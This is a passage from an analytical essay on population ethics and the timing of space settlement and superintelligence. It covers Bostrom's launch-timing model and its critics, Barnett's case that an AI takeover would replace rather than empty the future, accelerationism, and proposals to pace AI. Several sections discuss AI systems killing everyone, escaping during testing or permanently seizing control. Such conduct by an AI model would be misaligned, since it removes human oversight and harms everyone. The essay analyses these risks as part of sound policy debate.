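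Narveson thought it wrong to have a child who would be miserable. He read the utilitarian principle as "if a person exists, he should be as happy as possible". Parents who have a miserable child break that rule, but a couple can't break it by having no child. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends the same asymmetry.

In *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, the philosopher Ben Bramble (2023) applies the objection to the distant future. He describes a wand that can create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe that nobody else can ever visit or contact. He thinks you do nothing bad if you put the wand down unused. He also imagines people who have achieved everything worth achieving and unanimously decide to have no children, and he sees nothing to regret in their extinction.

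Extinction today would be different, because it would cut the human story short. Bramble calls this deeply sad, though he doesn't think it bad beyond the harm to the last generation. He still thinks we have a powerful reason to prevent it, because we have reason to be people who understand human history and care how it continues. In *Lunacy*, Bramble (2026) argues against settling even the Moon or Mars.

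On this view, starting to settle the galaxies a century late is not a loss in itself, because human history continues in the meantime. Preventing extinction is still important, but its importance no longer grows with the number of galaxies.

Pummer (2016), in *Adding Happy People*, describes almost the same case as Bramble's wand but reaches the opposite conclusion. Pushing a button would create billions of happy people on lush planets, without requiring sacrifice or harming anyone, and Pummer thinks it would be wrong not to push it. Such cases seem unlikely to persuade anyone who already holds the opposite view.

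Miserable lives are a better test of the argument that creating people can't benefit them because they would otherwise not exist. If that is right, creating people can't harm them either, yet almost everyone thinks it would be bad to create a planet of people in agony. Bramble accepts that creating them would not be bad in itself, but says that only a dreadful person would do it. This seems backwards, because surely the person is dreadful for being indifferent to what those people would suffer. Narveson's rule avoids the problem, but it is about duties, while Bostrom's claim is about which outcomes are better. An outcome can be worse even if nobody has broken a duty.

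The best reply to the victim objection is a compromise. Chappell (2022), in *Saving Lives vs Creating Lives*, distinguishes reasons to help particular people, who exist or will exist anyway, from weaker impersonal reasons to want good lives to exist. We have both kinds of reason to save a child's life, but only the impersonal kind to create a child. One commenter suggested expressing the weight of the impersonal reasons as a share, C, of the total. C would be 1 for a total utilitarian and 0 for someone with a strict person-affecting view. Chappell preferred about 0.5 but said he could easily be persuaded of anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

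A lower C shrinks the loss from delay and the loss of future lives through extinction by the same factor, so it barely changes the ratio between them. Even with C at one in a billion, Bostrom's smaller estimate would imply a loss equivalent to more than 10,000 lives per second of delay. The objection therefore works only if C is practically zero. Bramble does think the chance that new happy lives have value in themselves is too low to take into account, but that position is very confident for a question that divides philosophers.

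A related complaint is that settlement would benefit only the settlers and their descendants. In *We the Living*, Ćirković (2026) quotes a version from a group of philosophers led by James Johnson-Schwartz, who point out that people who died on a ruined Earth would not enjoy the survival of the species. Ćirković replies that smallpox eradication in the 1970s mainly helped people in places such as Somalia and West Bengal, yet nobody denied that it benefited humanity. This is a fair answer to people who ask which part of humanity would gain, but it doesn't answer Narveson, because the people at risk of smallpox existed whether or not the campaign went ahead.

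If Narveson is right, his objection defeats the claim about delay as far as unborn people are concerned, but only weakens the claim about extinction. Delay can still harm people alive today, who may die before they can benefit from new technology.

### People as containers

Bostrom wrote that a civilisation could use the energy now going to waste to create "value-structures, such as sentient beings living worthwhile lives". Critics say this reasoning treats people as containers for value. The image comes from Peter Singer, who wrote that under total utilitarianism it is as if breaking a container doesn't matter if one can pour its contents into another without spilling any.

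Bramble imagines astronomers discovering that an asteroid will destroy Earth in 200 years. People who cared only about making future lives better could conclude that there were now far fewer lives to worry about. Longtermists would want to deflect the asteroid so that the lives it would prevent could happen. Bramble infers that longtermists care fundamentally about how much happiness the future contains, and only secondarily about the people in it.

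If lives were interchangeable, then by Bostrom's numbers it would be worth letting everyone alive today die to settle the supercluster one second earlier, as long as someone else could do the settling, because the lives gained would far outnumber those lost.

Chappell, in *Value Receptacles* (2015), agrees that treating people this way would be perverse, but argues that utilitarians don't have to. They can hold that happiness is good because it is good for the person who has it, and that each person's welfare is a separate good. He imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poison victims. If she is as indifferent about whom to save as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens, she is treating the victims as replaceable. Chappell thinks she should feel torn, because each victim matters separately. She can still weigh one person's welfare against another's, but a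 loss to one remains regrettable for that person's sake even when someone else's larger gain outweighs it.

Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar, who doubts that anyone could hold the container view. Lazar asks how someone could value total welfare for its own sake and the parts only as a means, when the total is just everyone's welfare taken together. Chappell's earlier paper contains a possible answer. Chappell doesn't care which foot gets massaged, because he values the overall pleasure and not each foot's share of it separately. Someone could think of people in the same way.

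Chappell admits that people who may never exist are the hardest case for his reply. We can't care about living strangers individually, but we would if we knew them, and a general concern for strangers can stand in for that individual care. But with merely possible people, there is nobody to know. He suggests that we can still want each possible life separately, "for the sake of the world, perhaps". If distant future people do turn out to be interchangeable, he says, every moral theory will have to accommodate that.

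Chappell's reply is weakest for merely possible people, who make up nearly all of Bostrom's totals. It also doesn't change the arithmetic, since a planner could regret each of eight billion deaths and still accept them for the sake of that second. Even if each new life counted half as much, the new lives would easily outweigh those lost. Ruling out the trade requires something more, such as a right not to be sacrificed. Bramble notes that MacAskill accepts moral limits of that kind.

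Some philosophers accept the container picture. Pummer explains that if, as Buddhists and David Hume believed, there are no separate persons, only sets of experiences, then it doesn't matter whether happiness goes into an existing life or a new one. He is more convinced by a simpler argument that extra happiness is good to some extent wherever it occurs, just as extra suffering is bad.

The container objection does not refute either of Bostrom's claims, because interchangeable things, such as banknotes, can still be lost. It is a stronger objection to what people might do to others to avoid the loss.

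### Worlds worth leaving alone

Other critics think unsettled worlds have value as they are. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) reviews several proposals to protect them, many modelled on the US Wilderness Act or the Antarctic Treaty. The proposals share the idea that people have obligations to planets and moons themselves, and should leave them as untouched as possible.

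The astrobiologists Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck proposed a system of parks on Mars in 2004. They suggested five rules:

- Visitors leave no spacecraft or vehicle parts in the park.
- Nobody lands unmanned spacecraft there.
- Visitors leave no waste.
- They enter only on foot or by surface vehicle along set routes, or by rocket at set landing areas.
- They sterilise the outside of suits, vehicles and machines so that these don't shed microbes.

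Parks protect particular places, such as part of the volcano Olympus Mons. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, proposed an overall limit. They argue that as long as economic growth remains exponential, humanity should use at most one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable material and leave the rest as wilderness.

They chose one-eighth because it is three doublings away from using everything. They assumed that the use of new material in space would grow by 3.5 percent a year, about as fast as iron use has grown since the start of the Industrial Revolution, and so would double every 20 years. People would have used an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt after 400 years, a quarter after 420, half after 440, and all of it after 460. The Kuiper Belt beyond Neptune might provide another 60 years' supply, and the distant Oort cloud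 of comets another 80.

The 400-year estimate appears to start from Earth's current iron production. If space mining began at a thousandth of that amount, reaching the limit would take about 200 years longer, but people would still have only 60 years to adjust afterward. Elvis and Milligan want to set the limit early, before powerful industries have reasons to oppose it. The limit would also leave plenty to use, since an eighth of the belt's iron is more than a million times Earth's known reserves.

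Their argument is about how to use resources. They want to protect future people from running out of material, and would drop the limit if growth reliably stopped being exponential. The argument doesn't depend on asteroids having any value of their own, and it is consistent with the view that human extinction would be terrible.

The limit would leave very little unused on a cosmic scale. It does not apply to the Sun, which contains nearly all the solar system's usable energy. Elvis and Milligan also allow heavier use in one place to be balanced by restraint in another. Mercury makes up only about a twentieth of the mass of the solid planets and moons other than Earth, so even dismantling it to build solar collectors might be within the limit.

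A stronger objection is that alien life or lifeless worlds matter for their own sake. Cockell writes that microbes have at least as much intrinsic worth as any other species. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, replies that a being's worth must come from something. In people and animals it comes from consciousness, which microbes almost certainly lack, and we value the microbes in our guts only because they help us digest food. He also can't see how a sterile world could have rights. But he thinks it would be grotesque to build a giant roller coaster around Olympus Mons, and that discovering microbes on Mars could justify delaying settlement to study them.

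Conservationists can deny that consciousness is the only source of value. A more practical reply is that settlers mainly need starlight, and planets intercept hardly any of it. Settlers could leave most planets untouched, and leave gaps in their collectors so that light still reaches them, while losing very little energy. They would still need some solid matter for machines.

The objection defeats the claim that delay is a loss only if untouched worlds are worth more than the civilisations that would use them. In that case, human extinction would also have the benefit of protecting those worlds from us, although it would still be a disaster for the people who died.

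### Expansion that multiplies suffering

The last objection, that a settled universe would contain more bad than good, would undermine both claims. If it is correct, delay prevents harm, and reducing the risk of extinction makes that harm more likely. In the example from the first section, a precaution raised the chance of settlement from 80 to 85 percent and reduced its value from 100 to 99. If those values were −100 and −99 instead, going at once would have an expected value of −80 and taking the precaution −84.15. The precaution would then be worse by 4.15, the same amount by which it was better before.

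Gottlieb uses a question from David Althaus to consider whether expansion would be good or bad: how many people would have to live in a utopia to make it acceptable to create a world where 100 others suffer extremely? Someone who answers 100,000 has an exchange rate of 1,000 to 1. On that person's values, expansion is good only if the future contains more than 1,000 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If the real ratio were 500 to 1, this person would oppose expansion, while someone with an exchange rate of 100 to 1 would welcome it, even if they agreed about every fact.

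The asymmetry that Narveson and Frick defend creates a similar problem. If happy lives add nothing and miserable lives count against expansion, a galaxy with a trillion happy people and one miserable person is worse than an empty one, unless expansion also helps people who would exist anyway. People who use the asymmetry to argue that empty space is no loss may therefore have to oppose settlement.

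Gottlieb is optimistic mainly because much suffering is a by-product of something else people want. Factory farms exist because they produce meat cheaply, and hardly anybody wants the animals to suffer. Raising livestock in space would be impractical, so settlement would encourage people to develop meat grown without animals. This argument is plausible for farming, but cruelty and harmful ideologies need a different remedy.

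Some gloomy forecasts don't make total welfare negative. Gottlieb discusses one by Kovic, in which ten billion people on Earth live about as well as today, two billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems, and half a million on Mars suffer from muscle disease and radiation damage. The settlements lower average welfare. But if the settlers' lives are still worth living, this future is better than one without them on most views that count new lives. People who think that only suffering matters would disagree, however happy the settlers were.

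In the 2026 book *The Case Against The Stars*, Peppiatt argues that nobody should begin effectively irreversible expansion until people have shown that they can reliably limit the suffering it would cause. That rules out sending microbes to seed life around other stars, launching self-copying probes, and founding independent colonies that could expand further. It allows settlement within the solar system, which Peppiatt thinks people could govern more reliably.

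Communication delays support drawing the line between the solar system and other stars. Gottlieb cites an estimate by Kohler, based on past empires, that a government can manage territory up to about three months away by one-way message. A radio message reaches Mars in minutes but takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun.

Waiting also loses little compared with the value of what people might learn. Suppose expansion has a 90 percent chance of going well and a 10 percent chance of being as bad as success would be good, and a century of study would show which to expect. Expanding without the study is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of a good future. Waiting, and then expanding only if the answer is favourable, is worth almost 0.9, because a century's delay loses only about one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies.

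Uncertainty about whether expansion would do more good than harm is a strong reason to delay it, but a much weaker reason to be indifferent to extinction, because people who survive can still decide to leave the galaxies alone. This argument holds only if they would hold back after learning that expansion would be harmful on balance. If some group would launch probes regardless of the evidence, waiting would gain nothing, and human survival would risk spreading suffering that nobody could later stop.

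## When to launch superintelligence for the sake of people alive today

Spending a century studying whether to settle the galaxies would lose about one 50-millionth of them, but nearly everyone now alive would die before it ended. For someone who counts only existing people, those deaths are the main loss from delay. Bostrom touched on this in 2003 and works it out in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper in circulation by February 2026. He finds that an early launch is often best even if it might well kill everyone.

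Bostrom leaves out future generations, along with matters he calls "arcane", such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that other writers had made, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

### Now or never

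Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

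which means that x must be below about 97 percent.

The limit is this high because the potential gain in remaining life is so large. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent. The 97 percent figure also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten did, the average remaining life would be 176 years and the limit about 77 percent.

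Bostrom considers the 1,400-year estimate conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. He adds that a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with ours, might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher. But failure could be worse than death. One commenter on the online version feared that whoever controlled the AI would keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failure meant 1,400 years as bad as success would be good, the highest tolerable chance of failure would fall to 49 percent.

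### How long to wait

Waiting a few years might make the launch safer. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 1 in 40 a year before launch and m₁ of 1 in 1,400 a year after a successful one. Safety research reduces the launch risk, initially p, at a continuous rate r. (If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105.) Launching in year t gives an expected remaining life of

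E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p × exp(−rt))/m₁.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch goes well and by 1,400 years. E is greatest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk is already below p*, the best time to launch is now. The table gives p* and some of Bostrom's waiting times.

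| Yearly fall in risk | Risk worth accepting (p*) | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
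| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, but the correct figure is 31. A commenter found the misprint by re-running the model, and the formula also gives 31.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, while progress at a rate in between favours the longest waits. If progress is very slow, a year's wait removes hardly any risk, and more people die during the year than the extra safety would save. If progress is very fast, waiting for a low risk is worthwhile but takes only a year or two.

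The risk worth accepting doesn't depend on the starting risk, so a safety breakthrough can bring the launch forward without making it safer. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and falling by 10 percent a year, so that the best plan is to wait 9.4 years until it reaches 19 percent. If a breakthrough cut the risk to 19 percent now, the best plan would be to launch immediately. That would save the people who would have died waiting, but the risk at launch would still be 19 percent. Binder raised a related worry in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. Selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

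### How much the ethical view decides

Binder's rule is to wait while the chance of success is growing proportionally faster than the losses from waiting. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a year's wait reduces it to 18 percent, which saves 2 people in every 100. At Bostrom's mortality rate, 2.5 people in every 100 die during that year, and an immediate launch would have saved 80 percent of them, which is also 2 in every 100. The gain and the loss are equal, so the best time to launch is now. Bostrom instead gets a wait of eight months, partly because the risk in his model falls fastest at the start of the year and partly because he also counts the years people live before the launch.

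The earlier impersonal calculation used the same rule and the same assumptions about AI, but the only loss from waiting was a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction from other dangers, and the result was a wait of 30 years. Counting only existing people raises the annual loss to 2.5 percent. This makes the launch three decades earlier and raises the acceptable risk of killing everyone from about 1 percent to 20 percent.

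Some of that difference comes from Bostrom's assumption that mortality is constant. An average of 40 remaining years is about right, but most of the deaths come late in that period. About 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population each year. With that figure, Binder's rule gives a wait of about ten years and a launch risk of about 7 percent. The 97 percent result depends only on average lifespans, so it isn't affected, but Bostrom's shorter waiting times are probably too short.

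### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three complications. The next table introduces them one at a time, and each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it. The limits in the second column follow from his formulas, and the waits come from his tables.

| Assumption added | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Wait at 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Wait at 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Wait at 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
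| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11 years | 76 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 27 years |
| People are moderately risk-averse | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 32 years |

Discounting usually favours a later launch when the aim is to benefit people alive today, although it favours haste when the aim is to settle other galaxies. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life, so people have much less to gain from a launch that could kill them soon. If life after launch would be much better than life now, discounting can instead favour an earlier launch, because the better life is worth less today the longer people wait for it.

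The prospect of better lives after launch favours launching earlier, but only up to a point, because a failed launch would deliver none of those benefits. With a 3 percent discount rate and risk falling by 10 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 34 percent, however good life would be afterwards.

Bostrom takes his estimates of risk aversion from health economics. They imply that a life twice as long is worth about 1.67 times as much, so someone with those preferences would risk their remaining life for a chance of at least 60 percent to double it. That seems rather bold, and Bostrom says few people would accept the bet at even odds. But even the strongest risk aversion he tests lengthens the waits in the two middle columns only to 1.9 and 9 years.

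### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far the model has assumed that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with safety work. One of his scenarios has five stages:

- For the five years before AGI exists, risk falls by 5 percent a year.
- For the next 0.3 years, it falls at a rate of 70 percent a year.
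- For the year after that, it falls by 25 percent.
- For another five years, it falls by 5 percent a year.
- After that, it falls by 2 percent a year.

The second stage lasts less than four months but cuts the risk by 30 percent, as much as seven years of work would at the earlier rate. The best pause once AGI exists is about nine months if the initial risk is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent. A planner who could also choose when AGI arrives would skip the first five years in both cases, then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

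He chose these rates for illustration, and the case for rushing to capability is much weaker without the burst. The model also puts all of the AI's own catastrophic risk at launch. If the system could escape during testing or be stolen, reaching capability sooner would bring some of the danger forward too.

Bostrom considers that the world might become more dangerous while the launch of a finished system is delayed, for instance because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons. Doubling the death rate during the pause shortens it from nine months to less than four. A breakthrough against ageing would lengthen the pause. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, he suggests, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of them could expect to live to see the launch.

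One commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a longevity breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far, and that getting treatments to most of the world would be hard. He also thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which would be another reason to pause late.

A fixed date is also a poor plan if tests can reveal how dangerous a system is. Bostrom imagines tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner initially considers seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, equally likely. In the five-stage scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause by two years. The tests help only if developers act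 on the results.

Developers also have to be able to pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, shorter than many of the pauses he calculates. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but he fears it might drive the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. For such reasons, he says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

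### Who should want to hurry

People of different ages should want different launch dates. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent and falling by 10 percent a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone who expects to live 8 more years should want to launch at once, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait about 13 years. The sick and the poor also have less to lose if the launch goes wrong.

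Many theories of social policy give extra weight to people who are worse off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch. The view that a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little would instead favour a later launch, because the young would be risking a great deal for a small gain. He rejects this view because much of what makes extreme old age unattractive, such as illness and loneliness, would be gone if the technology worked.

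### How much risk an economist's planner would accept

Economists have asked a similar question about wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones studies a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

For example, suppose running the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, and that a year of life at today's living standards is worth six times what people consume in it. If the value of an extra dollar falls by half each time consumption doubles, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it falls by three-quarters, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent.

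Jones found that the planner will tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. People who are already rich gain little from more consumption, but each extra year of healthy life may be worth nearly as much to them as the year before. The value of extra years of life is also the main reason Bostrom's limits are so high.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth after an AI takeover. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might give up the technology if the risk couldn't be eliminated. The planner would accept the gamble only if wealth could improve a year of life without limit, and even then would pay heavily for safety.

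The limit restricts how much growth can improve people's lives. In the second case above, where an extra dollar loses three-quarters of its value each time wealth doubles, infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is today. No amount of growth could then justify a one-off extinction risk of more than about 14 percent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. Someone could accept that conclusion and still agree with Bostrom about timing, because faster safety progress is valuable in his model too.

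### Killing 97 percent to save the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch, rather than the chance that everyone does. One commenter pointed out that, on this reading, if 1,400-year lives justify a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, they also justify killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live that long. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, since the survivors could rebuild.

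Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He added that there might be reasons to treat killing people differently from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone has the same chance.

Those replies explain why the massacre might be worse than the gamble, but they don't make the gamble more attractive. The commenter noted that the more elaborate models have the same problem. In the timing model, if the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, people launch at a 32 percent risk. Risk aversion doesn't distinguish between the two cases either, because each person faces the same odds in both.

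### Preferences, consent and future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's welfare but mostly ignores what they want. Häggström expects most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and finds it shocking that Bostrom never mentions consent.

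The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the comments. He said that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a surgeon would ask the patient before operating. Bostrom replied that an analysis can inform a choice whoever makes it. He also argued that people love their parents as well as their children, so the two concerns might roughly cancel out. This argument is plausible for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover grandchildren who haven't been born.

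Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the ethical view itself. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. That isn't quite right if success meant 1,400 years of life, because the chance of success would have had to exceed about 3 percent. But if it meant a million years, a chance of 1 in 25,000 would have been enough.

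Bostrom said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one view in a moral parliament, and thinks it is worth working out what each view implies. He also argued that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about extinction.

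Häggström calls this kind of defence a motte-and-bailey, in which an author makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. The charge has some force. Bostrom states his assumptions clearly, but in his conclusion he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as support for acceleration, Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

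Bostrom also planned to analyse the best timing for reducing existential risk, but he left that for future work "which might never get done". The commenter who found the misprint tested how much the omission matters. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best launch date for people alive today is after eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years. They would still expect to live about 1,008 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent. By Bostrom's 2003 estimate, that reduction would justify a delay of more than 100 million years.

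## Cosmic stakes in the debate over pausing or speeding up AI

Bostrom left future generations out of his 2026 timing model, but they are central to the best-known longtermist case for slowing AI down. That case applies his 2003 exchange rate between speed and safety to AI:

1. The reachable universe could support an astronomical number of good lives, and a year's delay loses only about one part in five billion of it.
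2. An existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it.
3. AI systems far more capable than people might kill everyone or permanently take control.
4. Delay would give researchers and governments time to make that less likely.
5. Delay is therefore worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly, although people will die waiting for medicine that AI could have developed sooner.

Many effective altruists find this argument convincing. Critics have disputed nearly every part of it, and the people who proposed specific limits on AI in 2026 mostly based their case on much more immediate dangers.

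### An empty universe or a different owner

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, denies that an AI catastrophe would lose nearly everything, an argument he has been developing since 2024. An asteroid that sterilised the Earth would leave nobody to settle space, but AI systems that killed everyone would still be running and would probably build their own civilisation, which might settle the galaxies instead. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement, in which eight billion people would die but the universe wouldn't stay empty. He therefore thinks the right comparison is between the people AI might kill and the people it might save.

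An AI takeover could still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, depending on how good the AI civilisation would be. In the terms used earlier for aliens, AI would take nearly every galaxy that humans didn't, so keeping humans in control is worth about 1 − r per galaxy, where r is the value of an AI-controlled galaxy relative to a human-controlled one. A utilitarian can't assume that r is low merely because the AI civilisation isn't human.

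The value of a future filled with AI systems could be low because the systems feel nothing. Barnett thinks this worry assumes, without justification, that biology has some special quality that computers can't reproduce. But even if AI systems are conscious, their experience might be very unlike ours. One commenter suggested that they might have only fleeting moments of experience, or feel agony that stops only when people give them positive feedback. Their goals might also have little to do with anyone's welfare.

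David Denkenberger, another commenter, argued that the two futures are extremely unlikely to be exactly equal in value, and that even a tiny difference is astronomical across the whole universe. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone the loss of human control. Denkenberger replied that even if that loss were 99 percent likely, the remaining 1 percent chance of avoiding it would still make the stakes astronomical.

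The arithmetic supports Denkenberger on the size of the stakes. Suppose AI would use the galaxies 90 percent as well as humans would, and preventing a takeover has only a 1 percent chance of keeping humans in control permanently. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point would then save 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one part in 100,000, of the future's value. That would justify a delay of 50,000 years, which is far less than the usual figure of 50 million but still far longer than anyone proposes.

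However, a large difference in value doesn't show which future is better. If AI has an equal chance of using the galaxies twice as well as humans would and of wasting them completely, the two futures have the same expected value. As with expansion that might do harm, caution is still better in one respect if people would act on what they learned, because it keeps the choice open. They could hand control to AI later, but they probably couldn't undo a takeover.

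Some AI disasters would leave the universe empty. A commenter pointed out that AI might help someone build a biological weapon before machines could maintain themselves. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI systems would stop too.

### Forecasts and deaths

Barnett also doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a delay over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years, and nobody would accept a ruinous war because of its calculated benefits in the distant future. He thinks advocates of delay need to show that it would make a lasting and predictable difference beyond postponing an AI-controlled world.

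Some broad forecasts are easier to make than detailed ones. A commenter imagined someone five million years ago trying to predict how the arrival of humans would affect chimpanzees. That person would have no hope of predicting the details, but might guess that humans would dominate and chimpanzees would decline. If MacAskill is right about permanent control, the effects of choices about AI could last far longer than those of housing policy, though the direction of those effects would still be hard to predict.

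In June 2026, Rob Wiblin criticized counting AI's distant benefits but not its distant costs. His criticism applies to Barnett only in part, because Barnett relies on benefits to people alive today. But those benefits include much longer lives, and a prediction that someone will be healthy in 500 years is a long-term forecast.

Barnett would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one. Counting deaths leads to the same conclusions. About 62 million people die each year, while ten percentage points of extinction risk amount to 800 million expected deaths. A decade at the present rate brings about 620 million deaths, compared with 80 million expected deaths from one percentage point of risk. If AI would prevent all of the deaths that occur during a delay, the break-even delay is about 16 months per percentage point.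 If it would prevent only some, the break-even delay is longer.

A commenter doubted that AI would save people so quickly, since new drugs take at least seven years to win approval. But if approval always takes seven years, delaying AI by a year still delays the drugs by a year. The more serious doubt is whether AI would cure most of what kills people.

Barnett favours acceleration mainly because he thinks the risk of extinction is very low and delay would hardly reduce it. Planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the problems and fixed them. He expects AI to improve in the same way, and thinks current models already behave well in the great majority of conversations. This evidence is good for failures that people survive and can study, such as plane crashes, but an AI takeover may leave nobody able to study it.

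### Growth as a cosmic goal

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, argues for speeding up AI on cosmic grounds. In its founding posts, the physicist Guillaume Verdon (writing as "Beff Jezos") and others argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself into structures that capture and use more energy. They call this tendency the "will of the universe" and urge people to help it along. They treat climbing Kardashev's scale of energy use as progress, and they don't care whether the minds that spread to the stars are biological.

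In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen calls for raising everyone's energy use to the American level and then increasing it a thousandfold. He also argues that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and calls it a form of murder when people die because others prevented the AI that would have saved them.

Even if matter tends to use more energy over time, it doesn't follow that using more is good. A forest fire releases energy quickly and benefits almost no one. If intelligence is valuable wherever it spreads, then value grows roughly in proportion to how far it spreads, and the usual arithmetic favours safety over speed. Andreessen's argument that slowing AI would cause preventable deaths is stronger, and it doesn't depend on reaching other galaxies.

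The cosmic argument for speeding up AI is stronger if a pause might never end. Ten years of delay loses about one part in 500 million of the reachable galaxies. If the pause also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping progress for good, the expected loss is half a million times as large. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011 became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. People who want a pause for the sake of the distant future should therefore care a great deal about how it ends.

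### Proposals to slow down

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from a group that forecasts AI progress, responded with four options for domestic regulation:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their most capable models, for instance by using all their computing power to serve customers.
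- **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies devote perhaps 70 percent to customers and 25 percent to safety research, and publish the safety work so that they gain little by disguising other research as safety.
- **Older models for AI research.** Companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago to help build new ones.
- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors estimate each company's existential risk, and the government caps it at, say, 1 percent a month.

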